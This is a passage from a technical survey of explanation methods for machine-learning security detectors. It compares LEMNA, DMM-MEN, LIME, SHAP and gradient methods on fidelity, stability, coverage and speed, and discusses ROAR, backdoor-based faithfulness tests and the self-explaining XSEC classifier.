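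An explanation that looks strange can still be accurate. For a photograph of a lion and a cat, DMM-MEN's explanation of the label "lion" included the cat's whiskers. Given only the selected segments, the network assigned "lion" a probability of 78.51%. Removing the whiskers lowered this to 20.31%. The network was using the cat as evidence for the lion, and a method that outlined only the lion would have hidden this mistake.

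A single explanation took 37.5 seconds for MNIST, 44 seconds for Fashion-MNIST and 139.2 seconds for ImageNet. The global fits took 105 minutes for MNIST and 115 minutes for Fashion-MNIST. Guo and colleagues consider these times acceptable compared with the time needed to train a complex model. That is a fair standard for a developer who inspects a classifier once, but a security team with 1,000 alerts a day would need more than ten hours of computing on one machine, even at 37.5 seconds per alert.

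### The objection to a single component

The referee who found the single-component assumption too strong also asked what in the model would keep the number of relevant components small. The stick-breaking prior favours few components overall, but it does not prevent several from overlapping near one input. Guo and colleagues proposed combining the coefficients of several components as a remedy, but did not test this in the main paper.

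For the absolute value, the two components are almost equally probable at $x = 0.01$, so weighting their slopes by their probabilities gives the feature a score of only 0.01. This remedy removes the risk of reporting the wrong sign, but it could lead the analyst to conclude that the feature hardly matters, although the output changes with it on both sides of zero. Reporting both slopes would be more informative than reporting one slope or the weighted average.

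A third referee called the restrictions on the model "very ad-hoc" but still supported the paper with what they described as a strong 7.

*Mixture of Linear Models Co-supervised by Deep Neural Networks* (2021) takes a different approach to global explanation. Because a single observation cannot show which linear relation it follows, the method queries the network at many simulated points around each small cluster of data, fits a linear model there, and merges clusters whose models make similar predictions. A separate model then assigns new inputs to the merged groups using only their features. The weights depend on the input, as in a mixture of experts, so the mixture can make predictions for inputs the network has never processed. However, forming the clusters requires access to the network's inner layers, and the result is a readable substitute for the network rather than an explanation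 of it. The experiments used two clinical datasets and two regression datasets.

### Security data

The main DMM-MEN paper contains no security experiments. All its results are on images, and it refers to a supplement for other learning tasks. Guo, Xing and Su did present the method as a security tool. Their talk began with malware, network intrusion and bot login requests, but the results they showed were for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The application they had in mind also involved images. It was to find the pixels that a criminal marketplace's identity check relies on, in order to fool the check.

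The code release includes a malicious-PDF classifier with a test accuracy of 99.18%, but the example explains its decisions using the plain Dirichlet process mixture, without the elastic nets. It therefore gives no evidence about what the elastic nets contribute on such data.

The size of the input also limits the method. Guo and colleagues did not attempt a global fit for ImageNet because they had too little data to infer all the parameters, the fit would have required a great deal of computation, and known ways of shrinking the images did not preserve the data well enough. DMM-MEN handled images of 784 pixels. The 135 PDF features are well below that number, but raw Android code has hundreds of thousands of features.

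Guo and colleagues expected DMM-MEN to perform less well on recurrent networks, because it treats features as independent and the features in a sequence depend on one another. They had already identified this limit in 2017 and planned to address it, which LEMNA's fused lasso in effect does.

No one appears to have published an application of DMM-MEN to security data since then. Later comparisons in the field used LEMNA instead. For example, *Can We Trust Your Explanations?* (2020) timed five explanation methods on Android malware, including LIME, SHAP and LEMNA but not DMM-MEN.

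## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Relevance scores cannot be checked against known correct values. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that anyone who knew which features mattered to a network would not need to estimate them. The scores still need some check, because the methods contradict each other. He, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, applied three methods to a network that looks for vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. In one snippet, one method gave the string-copying function wcscpy a positive score, another gave it a negative score, and the third gave it a score near zero.

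An explanation is faithful, or has high fidelity, if the features it ranks highest are the ones that drive the classifier's output. An explanation can make sense to an expert without being faithful. Warnecke and colleagues give an example in which the function memmove copies 100 characters into a buffer that holds 50. LIME highlighted memmove and counted an earlier call, wmemset, as evidence against a vulnerability. Integrated gradients highlighted wmemset. A programmer would prefer LIME's explanation, but the network may have learned to react to wmemset. Researchers therefore test fidelity by changing the input and observing how the classifier's output responds.

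### Six tests on one small input

Take an invented PDF classifier with four binary features: a JavaScript marker $x_1$, an obfuscated JavaScript marker $x_2$, a form $x_3$ and a title $x_4$. Its probability of "malicious" is

$$f(x) = 0.05 + 0.5x_1 + 0.3x_2 + 0.1x_3,$$

and it flags a document above 0.5. The document under study has all four features and scores 0.95. One explanation selects the two JavaScript markers, which is correct. Another selects the form and the title.

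Guo and colleagues introduced four tests with LEMNA. The simplest is the approximation error,

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - \hat p_i)^2},$$

where $p_i$ is the classifier's probability for file $i$ and $\hat p_i$ is the surrogate's estimate for the same file. If a surrogate returns 0.93 for the small document, the error is 0.02.

Their other three tests already appeared in LEMNA's sensitivity table. The feature deduction test sets the selected features to zero. The feature augmentation test copies the selected features' values into a file of the opposite class, such as a benign document that has only a title. The synthetic test keeps the selected features and gives all the others random values. The positive classification rate (PCR) should be low in the deduction test and high in the other two.

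Warnecke and colleagues use the classifier's score instead of its label. Their descriptive accuracy is

$$DA_k(x) = f(x \text{ without its } k \text{ top-ranked features})_c,$$

where $c$ is the original class. It registers a fall from 0.95 to 0.55, which PCR would miss. "Without" means something different for each detector. They set binary features to zero, replace Android instructions with one that does nothing, and replace tokens of source code with a vector of zeros.

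Some detectors represent a program as a graph, with statements or blocks of code as nodes, and the explanation is then a part $S$ of the graph $G$. Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Fidelity*, use a pair of scores, averaged over all graphs:

$$\text{fidelity}^+ = f(G) - f(G \setminus S), \qquad \text{fidelity}^- = 1 - \bigl(f(G) - f(S)\bigr).$$

They remove a node by blanking its features and leaving its edges in place. If the four PDF features were nodes of a graph, the same classifier would give the values in the last two rows below.

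| Test | JavaScript markers selected | Form and title selected | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction: output after removal | 0.15 | 0.85 | lower |
| Augmentation: output of the altered benign file | 0.85 | 0.15 | higher |
| Synthetic: share of random fillings still flagged | 100% | 50% | higher |
| Descriptive accuracy after one and two removals | 0.45, 0.15 | 0.85, 0.85 | lower |
| Fidelity+ (remove the important part) | 0.80 | 0.10 | higher |
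| Fidelity− (keep only the important part) | 0.90 | 0.20 | higher |

The names of the paired scores can mislead, because papers define them differently. *Explainable Attention-Guided Stacked Graph Neural Networks for Malware Detection* (Shokouhinejad, Razavi-Far and colleagues, 2025) defines both as the share of graphs whose label changes, so a good explanation has a low fidelity− in that paper but a high one in Cheng and colleagues'.

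Removing the part of the input that an explanation marks as important tests whether that part is necessary, and keeping only that part tests whether it is sufficient. The two tests can distinguish the earlier AND and OR classifiers, which had identical Shapley values. If an explanation selects only one of the two JavaScript markers, the AND classifier's decision changes in both tests, because the marker is necessary but not sufficient. The OR classifier's decision changes in neither, because the marker is sufficient but not necessary.

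### LEMNA's evaluation in 2018

Guo and colleagues compiled 2,200 programs at four optimisation levels, O0 to O3, and trained one function-start detector for each level. For the PDF classifier, they used 4,999 malicious and 5,000 benign files. In each case they trained on 70% of the data and explained decisions on the rest. They compared LEMNA with LIME, using 500 perturbed samples per explanation for both, and with a random selection of features.

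| Classifier | LIME's RMSE | LEMNA's RMSE | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function starts, O0 | 0.1784 | 0.0102 | 17.5 |
| Function starts, O1 | 0.1532 | 0.0196 | 7.8 |
| Function starts, O2 | 0.1527 | 0.0113 | 13.5 |
| Function starts, O3 | 0.1750 | 0.0110 | 15.9 |
| PDF malware | 0.1178 | 0.0264 | 4.5 |

The LEMNA paper describes LEMNA's error as an order of magnitude smaller than LIME's on both tasks. That is roughly right for code, but on PDFs the error is only about 4.5 times smaller. To support the claim, the paper compares what it gives as LIME's best result (0.1532) with LEMNA's worst (0.0196). Both figures leave out the PDF classifier, where LIME had its lowest error and LEMNA its highest.

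A more serious problem is that the error was measured only at the file being explained. For each test file, a surrogate was fitted around that file and its estimate was compared with the classifier's output for the same file. A surrogate can pass this test with a useless ranking of the features. In the small example, the model $0.05 + 0x_1 + 0.1x_2 + 0.3x_3 + 0.5x_4$ has the right coefficients in reverse order, but it also returns 0.95 for the document, so its error is zero. A mixture has a further advantage if the component that fits the file best supplies the estimate, since one of six lines will often pass close to a single point. LIME's surrogate generally doesn't match the classifier's output at the original input, as Garreau and von Luxburg later proved for its tabular form. The RMSE figures therefore show that LEMNA reproduces the classifier's output at the explained input much better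 than LIME does, but they are weak evidence about which features matter. The error on fresh perturbed samples would have been more informative, provided the component was chosen in advance.

The other three tests provide better evidence because they use the ranking. When Guo and colleagues zeroed only the five top-ranked bytes out of 200, the PCR of the function-start detectors fell to 25% or less, and with 35 bytes it fell almost to zero. When they copied the top five features of a PDF into a file of the other class, 75% of the altered files took on the first file's label. Inputs that kept only the top five features and had random values elsewhere retained their original label 85% to 90% of the time. LEMNA outperformed LIME and random selection by a wide margin in all three tests.

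On PDFs, LIME did no better than random selection. Guo and colleagues argue that the sparse feature vectors make the decision boundary hard to approximate. This is plausible, but Warnecke and colleagues later found that LIME outperformed LEMNA on the same kind of classifier, so the result may depend on how each team configured LIME.

The PDF tests also treat absent features differently. For the malicious PDF discussed earlier, the deduction test sets all five features in the explanation to zero, which changes only the two JavaScript markers. The three metadata properties are already zero, so they could be irrelevant without affecting the result. They count in the augmentation test, because copying their zeros into a benign file deletes its metadata.

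### Inputs unlike any real file

All tests of this kind assume that the output changes because the classifier has lost evidence. But it could also change because the altered input is unlike anything in the training data. Hooker and colleagues measured this effect using ResNet-50, a standard image network, and the ImageNet photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour, accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered images still contained most of the evidence, and the original network failed because it had never processed such images.

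Altered programs can be just as unnatural. When LEMNA's synthetic test on code keeps five selected bytes, the other 195 are random, and the result looks nothing like compiler output.

He et al. call one symptom of this problem random dominance. They deleted a fifth of the words from a snippet that a detector had scored as 100% vulnerable. Deleting the words with the highest plain gradients lowered the score by 72.33%, and deleting those that integrated gradients ranked highest lowered it by 72.39%. Deleting random words lowered it by 88.13%. Because random deletion lowered the score more than either method did, the test cannot show which method is better.

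That is a single snippet, and random choices do not outperform explanations everywhere. Cheng and colleagues masked up to seven tokens in programs from SARD, a public collection of test programs with known flaws. On VulDeePecker, the recurrent vulnerability detector from Warnecke and colleagues' comparison, masking seven random tokens lowered the score by 0.12 on average, while masking LIME's top seven lowered it by 0.65, so the removal test does distinguish an informed choice from chance in this case. It is easy to check whether the test does so for a given detector, and a result without a random baseline is hard to interpret.

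Tests that keep only the selected part also need to be compared with random selection. On code from real open-source projects, Cheng and colleagues found that random selection had a high fidelity− but a low fidelity+. Masking nodes at random hardly affected these detectors, so keeping almost any nodes preserved the score. This weakens some later results, such as those of Shokouhinejad and colleagues, who trained three graph networks and an ensemble of them to detect malware from control-flow graphs, which record the order in which blocks of code can run. They combined the three networks' explanations, weighting each by its network's influence on the ensemble. The combined explanation had a better fidelity− than those of the single networks and a similar fidelity+. They compared it only with the single networks' explanations, so the improvement could partly come from the ensemble being less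 sensitive to missing nodes. The ensemble was indeed more robust than the single networks when the researchers added fake edges to the graphs.

### Empty files and redundant evidence

Setting features to zero often favours one class. The small classifier gives an empty document a 0.05 probability of being malicious, so it labels any document benign once enough features are removed. Removing features from a benign document never changes its label, so its PCR in the deduction test is 100% for every explanation. If half of the test files are benign, even a perfect method cannot bring the overall PCR below 50%.

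The Android detectors in Warnecke and colleagues' study come close to this pattern. For PDFs the bias may be in the opposite direction, because a classifier may associate missing font markers with malicious files. Removing features from a benign file would then push its classification towards "malicious". Reporting the PCR for each class, alongside the PCR for randomly selected features, would reveal either bias.

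*A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues, 2026) uses Guo and colleagues' three tests, but sets the selected features to random values instead of zeros in the deduction test. This removes the bias towards whichever class an empty input belongs to and makes the test sensitive to features whose value is already zero, such as absent metadata. However, random values can still produce combinations that no real file has.

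In one evaluation on five security datasets, occlusion did best in the deduction test. This is expected because occlusion scores a feature by changing it and measuring the effect, which is nearly what the test does. A method has an advantage whenever it alters inputs in the same way as the test. LIME and LEMNA have this advantage in tests that set features to zero, because they learn from samples altered in that way.

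Redundant features cause a different error. With the earlier OR classifier, an explanation can correctly rank one JavaScript marker first, yet removing that marker leaves the output unchanged. The descriptive accuracy falls only once the second marker is removed too. If the explanation ranks twenty irrelevant features between the two markers, the curve stays flat while all twenty are removed, as it would if the explanation had missed the first marker. Keeping only the top-ranked feature would show that it matters, since one marker is enough to trigger the alarm.

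### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues' remedy for unfamiliar inputs is to retrain the network. Their test, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), works as follows.

1. Compute an explanation for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the top-ranked share of pixels in each image, from 10% to 90%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
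4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. The more it drops, the better the explanations.

The researchers trained five networks for each setting and tested 18 variants of gradient methods on three image collections. The plain gradient and integrated gradients were no better than a random choice of pixels. Two methods clearly beat chance: SmoothGrad-Squared, which averages the squares of scores from 15 noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of such scores. Averaging the scores without squaring them did worse than using a single score.

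ROAR does not quite measure fidelity, though, because the network in step 4 is not the one that the explanations describe. Hooker and colleagues' own check of the method illustrates the difference. They generated data with 16 features,

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10},$$

where the class depends on whether $z$ is positive, and $\eta$ and $\epsilon$ are noise. Only four entries of $a$ are nonzero, so only four features carry information about the class. They then removed features in the worst possible order, with the twelve uninformative ones first. Without retraining, the accuracy of a linear model soon fell, as if the ranking had been good. With retraining, it held until they had removed all twelve. They conclude that only ROAR recognises the bad ranking.

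The formula suggests another reading. The noise term $d\eta$ affects all 16 features, so a linear model can use the twelve uninformative features to cancel the noise in the other four. The original model depends on those twelve, so its accuracy falls when they are removed. A retrained model doesn't need them, because it can cancel the noise using the four informative features alone. ROAR therefore measures how much information about the class the selected features contain that the rest do not, whereas a removal test measures what one model uses, along with its reaction to unfamiliar inputs.

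Smutz and Stavrou's random forest relied heavily on a PDF's font count, but a forest trained without it was almost as accurate. Under ROAR, the font count would appear unimportant, even though an attacker could evade the original forest by changing that count. ROAR is therefore more useful to a developer who wants to know which features the task requires than to an analyst who needs to know why the deployed detector raised an alarm.

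Retraining does not solve the redundancy problem either. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every feature in a redundant set is removed, and they vary the share of removed pixels to detect such sets. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR and a variant called ROAD also have a bias related to how blurry the heat maps are, and advises caution in using either test to rank methods.

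### Planting the evidence

He and colleagues test faithfulness without removing anything. Their main idea is to build in a reason for the network's decision that the tester knows in advance. They do this with a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a network output a chosen class whenever the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger.

The evolving-model-with-backdoor test checks whether an explanation method ranks a backdoor's trigger higher as a network learns the backdoor, as a faithful method should. The tester trains a backdoor into a normal network and saves copies at regular intervals. For each copy $i$, the tester records the probability $P_i$ of the chosen class on an input with the trigger, and the trigger coverage $s_i = |o_i|/|t|$, where $t$ is the set of trigger features and $o_i$ is the part of it among the explanation's top features. The test score is the correlation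 between $P_i$ and $s_i$ across the copies. In an example with an image network, the plain gradient scored 0.979 and LIME scored 0.607.

The partial-trigger test uses a network that already has the backdoor and varies the sample instead. The evolving-model test uses no backdoor and follows a network through training. All three tests use inputs that the network has learned to handle, so unfamiliar inputs are much less of a problem.

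Every method seemed to fail on complex data under the traditional tests, but integrated gradients and a variant that combines it with SmoothGrad-Squared worked well under the trend tests. Hooker and colleagues had found integrated gradients no better than chance, so a method can look useful or worthless depending on the test. He and colleagues also report that data complexity affected fidelity more than network complexity did, and that methods chosen using their tests were better at helping developers find and correct faults in a model.

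A high correlation does not guarantee a good explanation. If the probability of the chosen class rises from 0 to 0.5 to 1 while the coverage rises from 0 to 0.05 to 0.10, the correlation is 1, but the explanation never includes more than a tenth of the trigger. Ruling this out would require reporting the average coverage along with the correlation. The backdoor test also assumes that the network learns at least part of the trigger. In addition, a compact planted pattern may be easier for an explanation method to find than the scattered evidence in real malware.

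### Comparison with known vulnerable lines

For vulnerability detectors there seems to be an answer key after all, since somebody has usually recorded which lines of code are at fault. Cheng and colleagues used such records to assess ten explanation methods on seven detectors. If $s^e$ is the set of tokens or nodes that the explanation selects and $s^v$ the set that belongs to the labelled lines, the line coverage is

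$$LC = \frac{|s^e \cap s^v|}{|s^v|}.$$

They computed it separately for the lines that trigger a vulnerability and the lines that a repair changes, using only vulnerable code that the detector had correctly flagged.

High fidelity did not imply high coverage. GNNExplainer, which looks for the part of a graph that best preserves the prediction, had fidelity scores between 74% and 92% on a detector called IVDetect, but its coverage ranged from 7% to 64% for triggering lines and from 18% to 66% for repaired lines. On VulDeePecker, LIME had the highest fidelity of five methods but covered fewer triggering lines than DeepLift, a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation with much lower fidelity. Coverage was low partly because seven tokens cannot cover a long line. With this limit, the maximum coverage of repaired lines on VulDeePecker was 83%, but the best method, SHAP, reached 28%, compared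 with 18% for random selection.

One example comes from curl, a widely used program for transferring data. The fix for a vulnerable function changed a single line to subtract "cut + 1" instead of "cut". The detector Reveal correctly flagged the function, but none of five explanation methods highlighted that line.

Such a miss may mean that the explanation misrepresents the detector, or that it correctly shows the detector relying on something other than the vulnerability. Further experiments by Cheng and colleagues support the second possibility. When they masked random sets of one to three nodes or tokens, 43% to 90% of the resulting label flips, depending on the detector, involved no triggering or repaired line. They also repaired vulnerable programs by hand in ways that the training data did not contain, for instance by shrinking the destination of a copy instead of enlarging its source.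 The detectors classified only 10% to 32% of these programs as safe, a far smaller share than for the original repairs.

If a detector depends on irrelevant text, a faithful explanation must highlight that text. Low coverage is then a fault of the detector, which the explanation correctly reveals. Cheng and colleagues conclude that fidelity is unsuitable for assessing explanations of vulnerability detectors. That is fair if the aim is to locate the bug, but not if it is to find out how the detector works.

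Cheng and colleagues tried to separate the two causes by retraining detectors on pairs of vulnerable and repaired functions of equal length, so that the classes differed in little except the repaired lines. On Reveal, the coverage of repaired lines by GradCAM, a gradient-based method, rose from 40% to 68% with seven selected nodes, but its fidelity fell from 0.45 to 0.21. This is the study's strongest evidence against fidelity, because the score fell while the explanation improved by an external standard. The redundancy problem may be responsible, since a network that relies on evidence in several places changes its output less when some of that evidence is removed. Cheng and colleagues caution that they did not rigorously test whether the methods describe the detectors accurately.

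The ground-truth labels used to judge explanations also contain errors. Cheng and colleagues cite an audit that found between 20% and 71% of the labels in existing real-world vulnerability datasets to be wrong. The labels in their own real-world data come from the lines a patch changed, and patches often change unrelated code too.

### What scores alone cannot determine

Even flawless relevance scores leave some questions about a classifier unanswered. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), by Bilodeau and colleagues, concerns methods that are linear and have the completeness property described earlier. A method is linear if its scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of its scores for each model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

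The theorem applies to any score $\phi$ for feature $j$ and any function $g$ that describes how the output should respond to small changes in that feature. A sufficiently rich class of models contains a model $f$ that behaves like $g$ near the input and for which every complete and linear method gives feature $j$ the score $\phi$. The score therefore puts no limit on the model's behaviour near the input.

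Suppose a detector has a single feature, the duration $x$ of a connection, with a baseline of 0, and the connection under study has $x = 2$. One detector returns $0.3x$. Another returns $0.9x$ up to $x = 1$ and $1.2 - 0.3x$ after that. Both return 0 at the baseline and 0.6 at $x = 2$, so completeness requires a score of 0.6 in both cases. If the connection lasts slightly longer, however, the first detector's output rises and the second one's falls. An analyst therefore can't tell from the score whether a longer connection would look more suspicious. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, in general, no test that uses only the scores can answer this question better than random guessing.

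The theorem concerns conclusions drawn from the scores without querying the classifier again, so explanations can still be useful. In the example, one more query at $x = 2.1$ answers the question. The theorem does not cover LEMNA's scores, which are neither complete nor linear in this sense, but that does not make them any more informative about the effect of changing a feature.

The theorem relies on models with many bends, such as large neural networks. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a different limit for very simple functions. A linear attribution with one score per feature cannot represent such a function if it has even one group of correlated features. The paper also shows that scores for groups of features can succeed where scores for single features fail. For the AND classifier, a group score would assign the whole effect to the pair of JavaScript markers. LEMNA's fused lasso does not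 do this, because its tied coefficients still describe separate effects.

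## Independent comparisons of accuracy, stability, coverage and speed

In an early comparison, Warnecke and colleagues tested LEMNA and five other methods, none of them their own, on four detectors. LIME was more accurate than LEMNA on all four, and two white-box methods were, on average, more accurate than LIME. Later evidence is more mixed, partly because each research team configured the same methods differently.

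### Six methods on four detectors

Warnecke and colleagues rebuilt four published detectors. Drebin+ is a perceptron that detects Android malware from features such as permissions, suspicious function calls and network addresses. Its dataset contains 129,013 apps. Mimicus+ is based on the PDF classifier from the LEMNA paper and uses the same 135 binary features, but has two hidden layers of 200 units. The other two are DAMD, a convolutional network for raw Android instructions, and VulDeePecker, a recurrent network. The rebuilt detectors' test accuracy ranged from 90.8% (VulDeePecker) to 99.4% (Mimicus+).

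The white-box methods were the plain gradient, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). The black-box methods were LIME, SHAP and LEMNA. The team wrote its own versions of LIME and LEMNA and used 500 perturbed samples per explanation for each. Its LEMNA had three mixture components instead of six, and its LIME weighted each sample by its cosine similarity to the original input.

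The choice of method mattered, since all six methods picked different top-ten features on VulDeePecker. The team compared them on six criteria. Descriptive accuracy and sparsity apply in any field. The other four reflect the needs of security work: an explanation should be the same on every run (stability), be available for every input (coverage), be produced quickly enough not to delay the analyst (efficiency) and withstand tampering (robustness). The paper calls coverage "completeness", which is unrelated to the completeness property of integrated gradients. The team ran no experiments on robustness and relied on earlier research, which shows that attackers can manipulate the explanations of both white-box and black-box methods.

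### Which features change the output

The table gives the descriptive accuracy, averaged over successive removals of the top-ranked features. Lower values are better.

| Method | Drebin+ | Mimicus+ | DAMD | VulDeePecker | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.446 | 0.206 | 0.499 | 0.574 | 0.431 |
| LRP | 0.474 | 0.213 | 0.504 | 0.625 | 0.454 |
| LIME | 0.580 | 0.257 | 0.919 | 0.571 | 0.582 |
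| Plain gradient | 0.472 | 0.213 | 0.858 | 0.856 | 0.600 |
| LEMNA | 0.656 | 0.405 | 0.983 | 0.764 | 0.702 |
| SHAP | 0.891 | 0.565 | 0.966 | 0.869 | 0.823 |

The Mimicus+ result is the most damaging to LEMNA because LIME outperformed it, scoring 0.257 to LEMNA's 0.405 (lower is better), whereas Guo and colleagues had found LIME no better than random selection on the same kind of classifier.

On Drebin+ and Mimicus+, all three white-box methods beat all three black-box methods (LIME, SHAP and LEMNA), even though a test that sets features to zero favours the black-box methods. The VulDeePecker column shows, however, that access to the weights did not guarantee a better explanation.

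The black-box methods performed poorly on DAMD because 500 perturbed samples are far too few for inputs as long as DAMD's. After LEMNA's top-ranked instructions were removed, the detector's average score was still 0.983. The study had no random baseline, but choosing instructions at random could hardly have done much worse.

### Sparsity, stability and running time

To measure sparsity, Warnecke and colleagues scale the relevance scores to the range from −1 to 1. For every $t$ between 0 and 1 they compute the share of features whose score lies within $t$ of zero, and they report the area under the resulting curve. A feature with the scaled score $r_i$ counts towards this share from $t = |r_i|$ upwards, so it adds $1 - |r_i|$ to the total. The area is therefore

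$$1 - \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}|r_i|,$$

or one minus the average size of a scaled score.

LEMNA's sparsity of 0.727 on Mimicus+ is equivalent to giving about 37 of the 135 features a full score, while integrated gradients' 0.858 is equivalent to about 19. On VulDeePecker, LEMNA reached only 0.416, equivalent to 29 of the 50 tokens, because of its fused lasso. The effect was worst on long sequences. For one malicious app in the DAMD data, LRP gave 14 instructions a scaled score above 0.2, while LEMNA scored 2,048 instructions above that level. Sparsity alone does little to show that an explanation is good, since a method that put all its weight on one irrelevant PDF feature would score 0.993.

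For stability, the team explained each input three times and measured how much the top ten features overlapped, or the top 50 for DAMD.

| Method | Average sparsity | Stability, lowest and highest | Time per PDF | Time per app (DAMD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.886 | 1.0 | 0.05 ms | 0.69 s |
| LRP | 0.873 | 1.0 | 0.002 ms | 0.013 s |
| Plain gradient | 0.867 | 1.0 | 0.008 ms | 0.011 s |
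| LIME | 0.772 | 0.040 to 0.480 | 28 ms | 0.74 s |
| SHAP | 0.757 | 0.007 to 0.440 | 430 ms | 4.5 s |
| LEMNA | 0.612 | 0.016 to 0.421 | 2,600 ms | 690 s |

LEMNA's overlap on the PDFs of Mimicus+ was 0.304, about four times the 0.07 expected from two random choices of ten features out of 135. Its overlap on the code in VulDeePecker was higher, at 0.416, but only about twice the 0.20 expected from two random choices of ten tokens out of 50. On DAMD, two runs shared on average fewer than one of their top 50 instructions.

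The white-box methods score 1.0 because their calculations are deterministic, which does not make their explanations correct. Fixing the seed of LEMNA's random number generator would also raise its score to 1.0 without improving the explanation. The low scores do show that much of the ranking depends on chance when 500 samples are used. An analyst who runs LEMNA once cannot tell which of the ten features would appear again in a second run.

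LEMNA was slow because it runs repeated constrained regressions. Explaining a thousand alerts would take about 43 minutes at 2.6 seconds per PDF and eight days at 690 seconds per app. The largest app, with 530,000 features, took about an hour. These times exclude creating and classifying the perturbed samples, so they understate the running time of all three black-box methods. The microsecond times for white-box methods on PDFs are also somewhat atypical, since the software processed the whole dataset in one batch.

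### Benign apps without a usable explanation

A method that learns by switching features off needs some perturbed samples that the detector classifies differently from the original. Warnecke and colleagues found that having 5% of the samples in the opposite class was enough for an explanation in some cases, so they counted the inputs that reached this level. Only 31% of benign apps in Drebin+ reached it, though the paper's appendix gives 32.6% in one place and 24.2% in another. The share was between 3% and 6% for benign apps in the DAMD data and 73.5% for benign PDFs. For malicious inputs, it was at least 95% for every detector.

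SHAP can produce an empty explanation. For one benign Android app, it gave every feature a score of zero, while the plain gradient gave nonzero scores.

The 5% threshold is only a rough indicator, because a regression on probabilities can also use changes that do not flip the label, such as a fall from 0.99 to 0.90. Some inputs below the threshold may therefore still get a ranking, though a noisy one.

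Benign decisions also have identifiable reasons. Most of the apps in the Drebin+ data are benign, yet removing the features that integrated gradients ranked highest lowered the average remaining score to 0.446, which could not happen if benign apps always kept their label. Integrated gradients can directly identify the right combination of features to remove, which random removal seldom hits.

### Working without the weights

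Warnecke and colleagues recommend integrated gradients or LRP to anyone with access to the network. They would use perturbation methods in security only where something else can make up for the missing explanations, and of these methods they prefer LIME.

They also suggest how to use white-box methods without access to the detector's weights. The user sends many inputs to the detector, records its outputs and trains a substitute network to reproduce them. The substitute's weights are known, so integrated gradients or LRP can explain its decisions, and the user takes these explanations as a guide to the original detector.

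The team trained three substitutes each for Drebin+ and Mimicus+, with one, two and three layers of 200 units, and explained them with LRP. The substitutes' top ten features overlapped with the original's by about 0.7 on Drebin+ and about 0.55 on Mimicus+. The Drebin+ substitutes overlapped more with each other (0.85) than with the original, so several substitutes can agree on an explanation that is wrong for the original detector.

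Even a substitute network that matches the original's output on every binary PDF vector can have different gradients, so its explanations may differ. A substitute may also reach the same labels by relying on different features, because malicious PDFs tend to differ from benign ones in many ways at once.

The team considers substitutes a good alternative to black-box methods because their explanations overlap more with LRP's explanations of the original network. But LRP's explanations may not show what drives the original's output. A more direct check would be to remove the features that the substitute's explanation ranks highest and send the altered file to the original detector. An auditor could do this for every alert, because it needs only queries. Training a substitute, however, assumes that the service allows enough queries.

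### More metrics and four experts

Bhusal and colleagues also favoured white-box methods, based on different evidence. They tested explanation methods on a detector of anomalies in system logs, a PDF malware classifier, and image classifiers under attack. They did not test LEMNA, but they mention findings that it may do worse than LIME and SHAP. In the comparison they cite, however, LEMNA was more accurate than SHAP on three of the four detectors.

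The paper measures faithfulness as the correlation between a feature's score and the fall in the output when that feature changes. Integrated gradients reached 0.777, occlusion 0.676, LIME 0.217, SHAP 0.171 and the plain gradient 0.105. The paper concludes that gradient-based methods consistently outperformed LIME, SHAP and occlusion, but these figures contradict that, since the plain gradient scored lowest and occlusion second highest.

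The difference may come from how the methods score zero-valued features. Multiplying the plain gradient by each feature's value, which gives every zero-valued feature a score of zero, raised its faithfulness from 0.105 to 0.668. If the test sets features to zero, those that are already zero cannot affect the output, so any method that scores them at zero has an advantage. Occlusion and integrated gradients with a zero baseline also score them at zero.

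For the PDF classifier, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT returned the same ten features in the same order. SHAP shared six of those features, while LIME and occlusion each shared only one. LIME's top ten included three kinds of JavaScript count, whereas the integrated gradients list had none and consisted largely of positions, such as where images occur in the file. This would make sense if the network received raw values instead of zeros and ones, because integrated gradients multiplies the average gradient for each feature by that feature's distance from the baseline, and a byte position is a far larger number than a count of scripts.

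Bhusal and colleagues then showed the explanations to four security experts. One, with more than ten years of experience in malware defence, said they would use only the methods that ranked the position of images first. The expert on system logs looked at a sequence of ten events the detector had flagged. Three methods gave the most weight to the first event, which the expert thought should not have ranked highly. Integrated gradients, LIME and occlusion gave the most weight to the event the expert would have chosen. All four experts found the explanations inadequate for real tasks.

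The paper warns against relying on metrics alone, because occlusion scored well but the experts judged its explanations poor. The warning is fair about usefulness, but an explanation that looks poor to an expert can still be faithful. Analysts who keep only the methods that confirm their expectations will tend to miss cases where the network has learned something irrelevant.

### A classifier built to explain itself

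Shreekumar and colleagues avoid post-hoc explanation with XSEC, a classifier that produces a decision and an explanation together. It works as follows.

1. During training, XSEC learns ten masks for each class. A mask keeps a small set of features and sets the rest to zero.
2. An encoder network converts each masked input into a list of numbers, and XSEC measures the squared distance $D$ between this list and a learned prototype, which represents a pattern typical of the class. The similarity is $s = \log\frac{D+1}{D+\epsilon}$, where $\epsilon$ is a small constant.
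3. A final layer turns the similarities into class probabilities.
4. To explain the decision, XSEC takes the masks with the highest similarities for the predicted class and adds them up, weighted by similarity: $w = \sum_i s_i m_i$.

XSEC's explanations are less specific to one file than those of LIME or integrated gradients, because XSEC uses the same masks for every input. Two malicious PDFs get different explanations only if XSEC selects different masks or weights them differently. Selecting three of ten masks worked best in most of the paper's tests, and allows 120 possible selections per class. Training also pushes the masks towards zeros and ones, so features that occur in the same masks get nearly the same score. The explanation does not show how the encoder, an ordinary neural network, combines the features inside a mask.

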